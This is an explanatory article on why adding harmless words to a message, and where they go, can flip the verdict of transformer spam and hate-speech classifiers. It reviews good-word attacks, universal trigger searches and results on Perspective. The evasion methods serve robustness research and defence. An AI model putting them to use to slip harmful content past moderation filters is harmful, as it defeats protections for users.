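# Inserted words and their position in transformer text classifiers: why harmless text at the start of a message can change the verdict

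## How a transformer classifier reaches a verdict and what inserted words can change

A text classifier is a model that scores a text for each of several labels, such as spam or not spam, and reports a verdict based on the scores. Mail services and online platforms use classifiers to detect spam, abuse and other unwanted messages. Many of these detectors are transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and GPT. They have a known weakness: a sender can sometimes change the verdict on a flagged message by adding harmless words, without changing any of the original ones. Such an addition is called a benign insertion. It is less settled why this works and whether the position of the added words matters.

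Suppose a spam detector flags the invented message "you won a prize click here to claim it". Three harmless words, "lunch was lovely", can go in three places:

- Start insertion: "lunch was lovely you won a prize click here to claim it"
- Middle insertion: "you won a prize lunch was lovely click here to claim it"
- End insertion: "you won a prize click here to claim it lunch was lovely"

A person would call all three spam. A classifier may give them three different scores.

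### From words to a score

The classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, this example treats each of the nine original words as one token. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers it learned in training. BERT-base, a widely used version of BERT, has 768 numbers per token (*EmotionX-HSU*, 2019). The embedding of "prize" is the same wherever the word appears, so the model also needs a positional encoding, which marks each token's place.

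Next comes attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the first transformer around it. From each token's vector the model computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The new information for token $i$ is a weighted sum of values:

$$z_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

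Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector. The fraction on the right is the softmax function, which turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to one.

That last property means each token has a fixed total amount of attention to distribute, so inserted words reduce the original message's share. Suppose all nine original words have the same raw score for some token, so that each gets one ninth of its attention. Adding three words with the same score cuts the original message's share to nine twelfths, or 75%. If the new words score one point higher than the original ones, the share falls to about 52%, and if they score one point lower, it falls only to about 89%. How much attention an insertion takes therefore depends on which words it contains as well as how many.

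After attention, a small network processes each token's vector, and the model adds the result to that vector. Attention and this network together make a layer. BERT-base has twelve layers, and each runs several attention calculations in parallel. Because the small network processes each token separately, attention is the only step in which the content of "lovely" can affect the vector for "prize".

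The classifier then takes one vector from the top layer, the readout $r$, and computes a score from it. With two labels the usual form is

$$p(\text{spam})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot r+b)}}$$

where training sets $w$ and $b$. The quantity $w\cdot r+b$ is the logit. A logit of 2.2 gives a score of 0.90, and with a threshold of 0.5 the detector flags the message. An insertion that lowers the logit to 1.1 leaves a score of 0.75 and the same verdict. One that lowers it to −0.2 gives 0.45, and the message gets through.

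Let $m$ be the gap between the probabilities of the top two labels, and let TV (total variation) be half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) prove that the label cannot change if $m>2\,\mathrm{TV}$. They study the computing set-up around a classifier, but the inequality holds for any two sets of probabilities, so it also applies to insertions. If a message is at 0.90 spam and 0.10 not spam, the gap is 0.80, so an insertion has to move each probability by at least 0.40 to change the label.

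### Encoders, decoders and the readout

Developers use both main kinds of transformer, encoders and decoders, as classifiers. In an encoder, such as BERT, every token can attend to every other. In a decoder, such as the GPT models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues describe a causal mask that enforces this by setting the raw score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero.

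The mask has a consequence that is easy to work out for the example message.

| Insertion | Original words that change position | Original words whose vectors the new words can reach in an encoder | The same in a decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All nine | All nine | All nine |
| Middle | The last five | All nine | The last five |
| End | None | All nine | None |

In a decoder, inserting words at the end of the message does not change the computation for any of the nine original words. It can still change the verdict, because the verdict may come from a token after those words.

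Transformer classifiers commonly read the verdict from their token vectors in one of three ways. BERT puts a [CLS] token at the front of every text, and classifiers built on BERT usually read the verdict from that token's vector in the last layer. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) tries to improve on this baseline, citing earlier findings that the vectors of other tokens also hold information about the whole sentence. Decoder classifiers usually read from the last token, because it is the only one that can attend to the entire text. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in its classifiers for film reviews and spam. The third option is to average the vectors of all tokens. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) notes that averaging gives every position the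 same weight, so any preference for one part of a text has to arise earlier in the model or in its training.

On ordinary text, the choice between the last token and the average makes little difference. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compares readouts in Llama-3.2-3B, a decoder from Meta, using F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. On a task with five classes, the last token scored 0.853 and the average 0.864. On a task with fourteen possible labels, the last token scored 0.866 and the average 0.851. A new [CLS] token at the front scored only 0.301 on the first task and 0.000 on the second. The paper attributes these low scores to a limited training budget and the frozen model around the new token. A simpler explanation is the causal mask, which lets a token at the very front of a decoder attend only to itself, so a verdict read from that token comes from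 a vector that is identical for every message.

Two classifiers with similar accuracy on ordinary text can respond differently to inserted words. If a classifier bases its verdict on the last token, inserting harmless text at the end puts a harmless word, or the end marker just after it, in that position. If it averages over the whole message instead, the same three words make up three of the twelve words averaged, wherever they are inserted.

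### How the model knows where a word stands

The attention sum does not depend on token order. An encoder with no positional encoding and a [CLS] or average readout would give the three versions of the example message exactly the same score, because they contain the same twelve tokens. The position of the inserted words can affect the score only through the positional encoding, the causal mask, the place of the readout, or a length limit that cuts off part of the text. Training determines how these affect the score.

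Vaswani and colleagues used fixed sine and cosine waves as positional encodings and found that learned encodings worked about equally well for translation. Three other schemes matter for today's classifiers.

A model with learned absolute encodings, such as BERT or GPT-2, stores one trained vector per position and adds it to the embedding of the token at that position. When "prize" moves from the fourth position to the seventh, its input vector changes.

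Rotary encoding rotates each token's query and key vectors by angles proportional to the token's position. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, so position affects the result only through the distance between them.

Linear distance bias, known as ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each raw attention score and leaves the embeddings unchanged. The penalty grows linearly with the distance between the two tokens, so a distant token gets less attention than a near one with the same content.

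### What an insertion changes

Most obviously, inserted words change the evidence. If "lunch" and "lovely" appeared mostly in ordinary mail during training, adding them pushes the score towards "not spam". The insertion also reduces the original words' share of the attention or of the average. This second effect, dilution, occurs even when the added words aren't evidence for either label.

A toy calculation separates the two. If the readout is an average, $b$ is zero and we ignore what the layers do, the logit is the average of one number per word. The nine original words average 2.2, which gives a score of 0.90. Adding three neutral words, which contribute zero, lowers the logit to 1.65 and the score to 0.84. Adding three words at −2 instead lowers them to 1.15 and 0.76. In this model, neutral words can pull the score towards 0.5 but never below it, while ten words at −2 are enough to flip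 the verdict. If $b$ is negative, so that the detector defaults to "not spam" in the absence of evidence, enough neutral words can also flip the verdict.

Words placed before the message also push it to later positions (displacement). *EmoRAG* (2025), a study of systems that retrieve documents for language models, describes the effect on the input vector. When $m$ tokens go in front, the vector for a word $w$ at position $i$ changes from $E_{\text{token}}(w)+E_{\text{pos}}(i)$ to $E_{\text{token}}(w)+E_{\text{pos}}(i+m)$. Inserting words at the end causes no such change. The formula applies only to models that add an absolute position vector to each embedding, which many newer models do not do, so *EmoRAG* goes too far in calling this a general weakness of transformers.

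Two studies suggest that the type of encoding matters. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, found that models with learned absolute encodings did noticeably worse on sentences that started at a later position than usual. Kasa and colleagues later isolated the effect in classifiers by varying the amount of padding (blank tokens that the model masks out) in front of texts, which shifted them without adding content. The shift changed 35,591 of 176,778 verdicts (20.1%) in GPT-2-type classifiers, which use learned absolute encodings, and none of 29,463 in Qwen3, which uses rotary encoding.

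The two models differ in other ways too. For example, Kasa and colleagues trained the GPT-2 classifiers from scratch, whereas Qwen3 came pretrained. But they also ran a closer comparison, in which they numbered only the real tokens, starting from zero, so that padding no longer changed their positions. The changes disappeared, and came back when they restored the old numbering. They also prove that the logits stay identical when every positional effect depends only on the distance between tokens, the mask excludes all padding, and the classifier reads its output from the same token. So displacement alone can change a verdict in some models but not others. But the 20.1% is a poor guide to what three inserted words would do, because padding can shift a text much further than three words can.

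Where words are inserted can still affect a model that uses distance-based encodings. An insertion at the start leaves the distances between the nine original words unchanged, but in a model that reads from [CLS], it moves them all three places further from that token. An insertion at the end does the same in a model that reads from the last token. An insertion in the middle moves "prize" further from "click". Blank padding in front of a text changes none of these distances, so the zero for Qwen3 does not cover these cases.

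Finally, a longer text may exceed the model's limit, 512 tokens for BERT-base, and truncation usually drops whatever stands at the end.

### Why detection is lopsided

Adding an insult to a polite message makes it abusive, but adding polite words to an insult normally leaves it an insult. As Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) put it in *All You Need is "Love"*, "Hate speech and non-hate speech are not reversible". For most detection tasks, the right rule is close to "flag the message if any part of it is harmful", so adding pleasant filler should not clear a harmful message. Some additions can, such as a sentence that presents the abuse as a quotation to be criticised, but they change the message's meaning and so are not benign insertions.

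Classifiers do not learn that rule automatically. Training teaches them to separate abusive examples from harmless ones, and words typical of harmless examples help them do so. If few training examples surround abuse with friendly text, training does little to stop a classifier from letting friendly words offset abusive ones.

Gröndahl and colleagues tested this on seven hate speech classifiers by appending between 10 and 50 harmless words to hateful texts. The models predate transformer classifiers and the words always went at the end, so the results show how harmless words can offset hateful ones but can't show whether position matters. F1 on the hate class fell from 0.75 to 0.48 in a simple model based on character sequences, and from 0.70 to 0.27 in a recurrent neural network. When the added words came from the harmless examples in the network's training data, its F1 fell to 0.15.

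One model's F1 hardly changed when common words were added, falling from 0.50 to 0.48. The model had three labels (hateful, offensive and neither), and most of its training texts were offensive but not hateful. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that everyday words are not evidence for "offensive", so adding them did little to move a text out of the hate class. Dilution alone is a poor explanation for this, because it should weaken the hateful passage in this model too. The result fits the counterweight explanation well, but it comes from a single model whose F1 was already low.

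In some classification tasks, added words can change the correct verdict. Praise added to a hostile film review may make it a mixed review, in which case a changed verdict is not an error. Experiments on film reviews are common in this literature, but they are better evidence of how insertions affect a model than of how often a detector would miss something harmful.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure of an insertion's effect is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts whose verdict the insertion changes. Suppose a detector flags 95 of 100 spam messages. If adding three harmless words to the start of each message makes it classify 19 of those 95 as ordinary mail, the attack success rate is 19 out of 95, or 20%. The five messages the detector originally missed do not count because they had no correct verdict to change.

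Papers calculate this rate differently. He and colleagues define it as a fraction of all attacked texts, which would make it 19% here. The difference between the definitions is small for an accurate classifier and grows as accuracy falls. The number of attempts matters more. One of the attacks that He and colleagues use can try up to 500 random insertions on a text and counts as a success if any of them works, so the rate would be far lower for a single random insertion.

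The success rate also leaves out score changes that don't cross the threshold. In the padding experiments of Kasa and colleagues, probabilities shifted even for texts that kept their label, by an average total variation of 0.07 in small models and 0.14 in large ones. Two insertions with the same success rate can therefore change the scores by quite different amounts, which is a reason to compare both success rates and score changes for insertions at the start, middle and end.

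### Four explanations

Four competing accounts try to explain why inserted words change a verdict and what role their position plays. The first is that the words count as evidence for the harmless label and would have about the same effect anywhere in the message. The second is that the transformer's structure, especially the causal mask, gives early words extra influence whatever they are. The third is that the model learned to give the start more weight because the opening of a training text was often the most informative part or the part that truncation spared. The fourth is that words have more influence the closer they are to the readout token, which would favour the start in a model that reads from [CLS] and the end in one that reads from the last token.

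## The view that the words matter and their place does not

The oldest of the four explanations predates transformers. Under this explanation, a classifier adds up the evidence each word gives for one label or the other, so a sender can change the verdict by adding enough words typical of harmless mail. Their position would have no effect, because a sum is the same in any order. This was true of the spam filters of the early 2000s, but it is less clear how much of it applies to transformers.

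### Filters that add up words

A naive Bayes filter learns from labelled mail how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages. It assumes that, within each class, words appear independently of one another (the "naive" part), so it can score a message $X$ with words $X_1, X_2, \dots$ by addition:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid X)}{P(\text{legit}\mid X)}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(X_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

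The left side is the log-odds of spam, which plays the same role as the logit in a transformer classifier. A word that is more common in legitimate mail contributes a negative term.

Suppose a message has spam log-odds of +4, a probability of 0.98, and the filter blocks any message with log-odds above zero. A sender adds ten words that each lower the log-odds by 0.5. The total becomes 4 − 5 = −1, a probability of 0.27, and the message gets through. The total is the same whether the ten words are at the start, in the middle, at the end or scattered through the text.

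A maximum entropy filter, which is logistic regression under another name, also adds up one weight per word, but training sets all the weights together so that the sum separates the two classes as well as possible.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how many added words it took to get spam past two kinds of filter. They trained both on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding any set of words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through.

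The table gives the number of added words needed to do that. In the first three rows, the sender has no access to the filter and has to guess. In the last two, the sender can test messages on the filter and see which ones it blocks.

| How the sender chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Makes matters worse | Makes matters worse |
| Common English words (best list) | 898 | 845 |
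| Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 |
| The first helpful words that testing turns up | 59 | 20 |
| The most helpful words that testing turns up | 29 | 9 |

The method in the last row takes more than 60,000 test messages, compared with 3,000 to 4,300 for the row above. Lowd and Meek calculated these counts from the filters' word weights. They also altered real spam, adding up to 100 words to each message until it passed. Adding the first helpful words found reduced the amount of spam blocked by 62.5% for naive Bayes and 99.8% for maximum entropy. Adding the most helpful words reduced it by 87.2% and 99.9%. Maximum entropy was the more accurate filter on unaltered mail, missing 31% less spam, but it relied on a few very large weights. Its most negative weight was −0.63, so a single feature could provide almost two thirds of the score change needed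 to get a message past the filter.

The first row of the table is good evidence that a word's effect depends on the class it appeared in during training, which can differ from how innocent the word looks. Random dictionary words are harmless to any human reader, yet they made messages look more like spam to the filters. Spammers had been padding their mail with random words for some time, and the filters had learned that unusual words were a sign of spam.

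If the inserted words work because the filter associates them with legitimate mail, changing that association should remove the effect. Lowd and Meek retrained both filters with altered spam in the training data, and each again blocked as much spam as before the attack, to within 1.4%. The words had become typical of spam too, so they no longer helped spam get through.

### When number alone is enough

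The view also holds that the number of added words matters. When a filter adds up word scores, even a nearly neutral word can flip the verdict if it occurs often enough. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) showed this on POPFile, a Bayesian filter that counted every repetition of a word separately. They took a real spam message that POPFile had scored at 0.9998 and added one common word 1,000 times. The filter's probabilities for that word were 0.536 for legitimate mail and 0.464 for spam. POPFile then classified the message as legitimate with near certainty.

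Their figures can be used to check the additive account. The log-odds of the original message were about 8.67, and each repetition subtracts $\ln(0.536/0.464)\approx 0.143$. So 61 repetitions would have been enough to change the verdict, and 1,000 should leave a spam probability of about $6\times10^{-59}$. The article reports $5.9\times10^{-59}$, which matches this calculation, and the calculation doesn't use the position of the words.

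Such an extreme result is possible only if the sum has no limit. Guillion and Graham-Cumming proposed capping how often one word can count, and other filters of the time already ignored repetitions. Transformers have a different kind of limit, because attention and average readouts both divide by a total.

Return to the toy model with an average readout, in which each token contributes one number to the logit. If $n$ original tokens average $a$ and $k$ added tokens average $c$, the new average is

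$$\frac{na+kc}{n+k}$$

Ten tokens averaging +2 and ten added tokens at −1 have an average of (20 − 10)/20 = 0.5. As with the sum, the order of the tokens doesn't matter. Twenty added tokens would bring both the average and the sum to zero, since dividing by a positive number never changes the sign. Another thousand would push the sum down to −1,000, while the average can't fall below −1. An average readout therefore rules out POPFile's near certainty, but it gives no extra protection against a changed verdict when the threshold is zero.

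This calculation assumes that each token has a fixed number, which is true in a naive Bayes filter but not in a transformer. A transformer's numbers come from the top layer, after attention has mixed the tokens and positional encoding has influenced them, so the same word can count for −1 in one place and −0.3 in another.

### Hate speech models that read words in order

Neural networks that process words in sequence can do more than add up each word's contribution, but tests by Gröndahl and colleagues in 2018 suggest that they often didn't. The table shows F1 on the hate class for their seven pre-transformer models, before and after the researchers added harmless words at the end. The last column is for models that also trained on altered copies of the training texts, a defence known as adversarial training.

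| Model | Training texts | Unaltered | Common English words added | Words from harmless training texts added | The same, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Simple neural network on characters | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | Tweets: hateful or not | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
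| Convolutional and recurrent network | Tweets: racist or sexist, or neither | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | Tweets: hate against refugees and Muslims, or not | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | Tweets: racist or sexist, or neither | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on words | Tweets: hateful, offensive or neither | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

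In every row, words from the harmless training texts did more damage than common English words, as expected if the effect depends on a word's association with a label. But the margin was only one or two points for the character models, and it was large only for the LSTM and one of the convolutional networks.

The three convolutional networks share a design but were trained on different texts. Adding common words lowered one network's score by 0.12 and the others' by 0.39 and 0.51, so the training data made a large difference. For the network trained on hate against refugees and Muslims, Gröndahl and colleagues found a likely reason while testing something else. Its vocabulary was so small that it replaced over 40% of the words in one set of tweets with a single "unknown" token, which it had learned to associate with harmless text. Almost any unfamiliar word would therefore make it more likely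 to classify a message as harmless. Training data doesn't explain all the differences, however, because common words hurt the LSTM far more than a convolutional network trained on the same tweets.

Adversarial training reversed most of the damage. The LSTM's score rose from 0.15 to 0.69, almost its original value. On this view, the training worked for the same reason that retraining the spam filters did. Once the added words also appear beside hateful text, they stop being evidence for either label.

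Since the words always went at the end, the recurrent networks could have learned to give less weight to the ends of texts, whatever words appeared there. This is much less plausible for the logistic regression on characters, which recovered from 0.47 to 0.67, because it counts short character sequences without recording where they occur.

The two poor recoveries also fit the view. Only about 5% of the texts used to train the first convolutional network were hateful. Words added to every training text would still appear mostly in harmless texts, so Gröndahl and colleagues expect the model to keep treating those words as harmless. Adversarial training made the three-label model worse, and they blame the same imbalance.

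### The "love" test and Perspective

The paper's title comes from a different experiment, which people sometimes cite as proof that a single friendly word can defeat a detector. Gröndahl and colleagues removed the spaces between the words of the hateful text and then added "love". F1 on the hate class fell to 0.01 or less in all five word-based models. But removing the spaces changes the original message, so this was not a benign insertion. Removing the spaces alone had already cut F1 to 0.01 or less in the word-based models and to about 0.55 in the two character-based ones. Adding "love" left the character-based models at 0.52 and 0.55. The experiment is therefore useful mainly for understanding how models split text into words, and it provides very little evidence about insertions.

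Gröndahl and colleagues tried the same combination on Perspective, a Google service that rates how toxic a comment is on a scale from 0 to 1. Nine insulting sentences that had scored between 0.88 and 0.99 dropped to between 0.15 and 0.37. These scores are for the 2018 version of the service. Google had already changed it once by then, and altered sentences that had fooled it in 2017 scored much higher when the researchers tried them again.

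*Not-in-Perspective* (2026) proposes a way to shield Perspective from inserted negations. Negations fit poorly with a view that ignores place, because "not" changes the meaning of the words next to it. For the same reason, they are not benign insertions.

### Searching for words that work on any text

Lowd and Meek's sender chose words by counting or by trial and error. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, automated the search for neural networks. Their aim was a universal trigger, one short sequence that pushes many different texts towards the same label. In symbols, they looked for the trigger $t_{\text{adv}}$ that minimises the average loss for a target label $\tilde y$ over texts $t$ from a dataset:

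$$\arg\min_{t_{\text{adv}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\tilde y, f(t_{\text{adv}};t)\big)\right]$$

The loss $\mathcal L$ is low when the model $f$ gives the target label a high probability. Trying every combination of words would take far too long, so the search uses the model's gradients, which say how the loss would respond to a small change in each input number. It starts with a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts. For each trigger word, with embedding $e$, it computes the average gradient $\nabla_e\mathcal L$ over the batch and looks for the vocabulary word with embedding $e'$ that makes

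$$(e'-e)^{\top}\nabla_e\mathcal L$$

as low as possible. This is a straight-line estimate of how much the swap would change the loss, so the search runs the best few candidates through the model, keeps the one that works best and moves on to the next word. It repeats the process until the trigger stops improving. The method needs full access to a model, but the finished trigger is just a few words.

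Wallace and colleagues first attacked a recurrent network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They excluded words with an obvious sentiment, since putting "amazing" in front of a bad review would prove little. Adding three words to the start of positive reviews still cut accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Accuracy was 46% with one word and 13% with ten, so the number of words mattered here as well.

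The clearest link to training data comes from their second task, natural language inference. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. Putting the single word "nobody" in front of the second sentence made an attention-based model label 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions. This model was not a transformer. Wallace and colleagues then ranked all words in the dataset by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than chance would predict:

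$$\text{PMI}(\text{word},\text{label})=\log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

"Nobody" ranked highest for contradiction, and most of the other triggers for that label also ranked near the top. "Nobody" is a negative word and may change what the sentence means, but negation can't explain the effect of "tv", one of the words the researchers took straight from the ranking without using the search. It cut the model's accuracy on entailment examples from about 89% to 1.45%. Ranking words by simple counts from the training data had therefore produced a word almost as destructive as those from the gradient search.

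The triggers also worked on a model that had not been used to find them. Inserting the word "nobody" cut that model's accuracy on entailment examples from 90.9% to 0.5%. The models had different embeddings but the same training data, so the triggers may have worked on both because both had learned the same word associations.

Triggers meant to move contradictions to another label fit this view less well, because they lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and no fixed trigger can create that overlap for every pair. They also did not repeat the ranking for film reviews, so the evidence that triggers exploit word statistics comes mainly from one dataset.

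### Tests on transformers in 2025 and 2026

In a newer test, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) attacked six filters. Two were transformers: a small one with an average readout, which they trained from scratch, and DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. They scored words by feeding them one at a time to a separate recurrent network, then added up the scores to pick sentences typical of spam and of legitimate mail. They then added a legitimate sentence to each spam message, or a spam sentence to each legitimate one.

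| Filter | Spam let through, unaltered | With a legitimate sentence added | Legitimate mail blocked, unaltered | With a spam sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 2.5% | 5.1% | 3.1% | 84.7% |
| DistilBERT | 5.0% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 45.5% |

The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts for 3,247 spam and 3,497 legitimate emails from the Enron collection. The small transformer's counts are safer to rely on than DistilBERT's, because DistilBERT's row for both attacks together is identical to another model's row, which suggests a copying error in the table.

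The result supports the claim that the words matter. A sentence's effect depended heavily on which label its words belonged to, and word scores from a recurrent network carried over to transformers. The result gives less support to the idea that evidence simply adds up. If it did, a legitimate sentence should help spam about as much as a spam sentence hurts legitimate mail, unless spam words carry much larger weights. Instead, the filters came closer to the rule that one harmful part is enough to condemn a message, which helps catch spam but can also block legitimate mail.

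One sentence is also a small addition. *PhishSigma++* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger one, padding phishing emails with words typical of legitimate mail at a rate of 80% of the body. A Bayesian filter's F1 fell to 0.02. The F1 of a DistilBERT model trained to detect phishing fell to 0.73, a serious but much smaller loss. The paper's own detector mostly compares senders, links and brand names and takes only certain keyword categories from the body, so the padding had little effect on it, and its F1 went from 0.968 to 0.958.

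Word associations can also cause false alarms. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, studied detectors for emails that carry hidden instructions to an AI assistant. Their text detector is linear, like Lowd and Meek's filters, and scores single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It wrongly flagged 65.2% of a set of harmless texts that contain words typical of attacks. Adding similar texts to the training data reduced this to 0.6%. The result fits the view, but the experiment involved neither insertions nor a transformer.

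### The missing comparison

None of the three studies supporting this view compared insertion positions on a transformer classifier. Lowd and Meek's filters could not detect word position, and Gröndahl and colleagues added words only at the end.

Wallace and colleagues did move some triggers from the front to the end, but in a model that answers questions by picking out a passage of text and is not a transformer either. With the triggers at the end, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 37.4% of "why" questions, up from 31.6%. The rate fell from 34.4% to 13.5% for "who", from 39.4% to 13.9% for "when" and from 42.9% to 31.6% for "where". Some loss was to be expected, since the search had tuned the triggers for the front. Shuffling the words around the planted answer also weakened the triggers, cutting the "why" rate from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%, a drop that a simple sum of word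 weights cannot explain.

The recent studies leave the same gap. Hotoğlu and colleagues do not report where in the email they added the sentence. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (Tang and Li, 2025) compared positions on BERT and GPT-2 and found a large advantage for the start. But its models read only the first 32 tokens of each email, so words added at the end of a longer one never reached the classifier.

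## The view that the transformer's structure favours early words

A filter that adds up word scores treats every position alike. In a decoder, the causal mask lets each token pass information only to the tokens after it, from the first token, which can reach all the others, to the last, which can reach none. According to the structural view, this gives early words more influence on the verdict regardless of their meaning, so harmless words should affect it more at the start of a message than at the end.

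### Three tokens and two layers

Take a text of three tokens and suppose that each token divides its attention equally among the tokens the mask allows. The first token can attend only to itself, the second splits its attention in half, and the third gives one third to each. In the matrix $A$, each row belongs to the token that attends and each column to the token it attends to:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\[2pt] \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\[2pt] \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}$$

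If a layer consists only of attention, the last token's vector after one layer contains one third from each token, as the bottom row shows. So far no position has an advantage.

The second layer works on vectors that the first layer has already mixed. The last token again takes a third of each vector, but half of the second token's vector now comes from the first token, and so does a third of the last token's own. Multiplying the matrices adds up these contributions:

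$$A^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\[2pt] \tfrac34&\tfrac14&0\\[2pt] \tfrac{11}{18}&\tfrac{5}{18}&\tfrac{2}{18}\end{pmatrix}$$

The first token's share in the bottom row is $\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac{11}{18}$. Each term corresponds to one route by which the first token's content can reach the last token. The second token has two routes and the third has only one. The first token's share is 79% after three layers and 99.95% after twelve. Without the mask, every entry would be one third at any depth.

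The same calculation applies to the example message, which has nine original words and three added ones. In a text of $n$ tokens, position $j$ has a share of $\frac1n\sum_{k=j}^{n}\frac1k$ in the last token after two layers. The table also uses the earlier toy scores (+2.2 for each original word and −2 for each added one), and the verdict comes from the last token.

| Insertion | Share of the added words after one layer | After two layers | Logit after two layers | Spam score |
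|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 57% | −0.18 | 0.45 |
| Middle | 25% | 21% | 1.33 | 0.79 |
| End | 25% | 4% | 2.01 | 0.88 |

The added words are the same in every row, but the message passes the classifier only when they are inserted at the start. Real decoders do not spread attention equally, and their layers do more than compute attention, so it is unclear how much of this advantage for early words remains in them.

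### Depth and distance

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of the three-token result. They treat the mask as a graph, with an arrow from token $j$ to token $i$ whenever $i$ may attend to $j$. Each route of $t$ arrows from $j$ to $i$ is one way for the content of $j$ to reach $i$ in $t$ layers. They call a token a centre node if arrows lead from it, directly or through other tokens, to every token in the text. Under a causal mask, only the first token is a centre node.

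Attention no longer has to be equal. Wu and colleagues assume that the query and key matrices stay below a fixed size, and that the value matrices do not blow up when multiplied together. Every permitted attention weight then stays above some small number $\epsilon$, because softmax never outputs exactly zero. So each layer shifts at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the share that other tokens still hold to the first token. None of it comes back, because the first token attends only to itself. The share of any later token $j$ after $t$ layers is at most

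$$C\,(1-(j-1)\epsilon)^t$$

where $C$ is a constant. This shrinks towards zero as layers accumulate, whatever the words are. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the process but doesn't stop it.

The theorem covers attention with one head (a single attention calculation per layer) and leaves out everything else in a layer. It also describes a limit as layers are added, and when $\epsilon$ is small, getting close to that limit can take far more layers than any real model has.

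Distance-based positional encodings pull the other way. If ALiBi's penalty is $m$ per token of distance, a token $x$ places back has a share roughly proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-xm}$$

The first factor is the number of routes, which grows with distance and depth, and the second is the penalty. After $t$ layers, their product peaks about $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens back. With $m=0.8$, the value Wu and colleagues used in their experiments, the peak is fewer than two tokens back after two layers and about ten tokens back after twelve. If the message is shorter than that distance, the peak falls on the first token. Rotary encoding has a similar but much weaker effect, because the components that Wu and colleagues analyse rotate by only about 1/10,000 of a radian per token.

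Tests of the theory used small networks that read eight pairs of items and labels, then had to label a ninth item that matched one of the eight. In training, the match was equally likely to be in any position. Adding layers shifted accuracy towards matches near the start under every position encoding tested. Both distance-based encodings reduced this preference, ALiBi more than rotary. However, the inputs were artificial vectors, and the experiments included no pretrained model.

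*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) provides some evidence from a pretrained decoder in which certain entries of the token vectors change steadily with position. Lowering the position numbers of the 400th to 600th tokens by 200 had little effect on these entries, while preventing the same tokens from attending to the first 400 had a large effect. The paper concludes that this position signal comes mainly from the causal mask. But blocking attention to 400 tokens also removes their content, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the mask's effect.

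### Why real decoders do not collapse onto the first token

Deep pretrained decoders do not show the collapse that the theorem predicts. One reason is the residual connection: a real layer adds the result of attention to the token's old vector instead of replacing it. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, include this by mixing the attention matrix with the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every token as it was:

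$$R=(1-\lambda)I+\lambda A$$

The number $\lambda$ is the weight of attention in that layer. Setting it to one half in the three-token example changes the shares after two layers from 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18 to 23/72, 17/72 and 32/72. The shares now form a small U-shaped profile, with the last token having the largest share (44%), followed by the first (32%) and the middle one (24%).

Herasimchyk and colleagues show that the mask moves influence towards the start as layers accumulate, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour recent tokens move it towards the end. They assume that a later token never gives any opening stretch of the text more attention than an earlier token does. In the models they examined, the average attention patterns violated this assumption in at most about 0.4% of comparisons, and only slightly.

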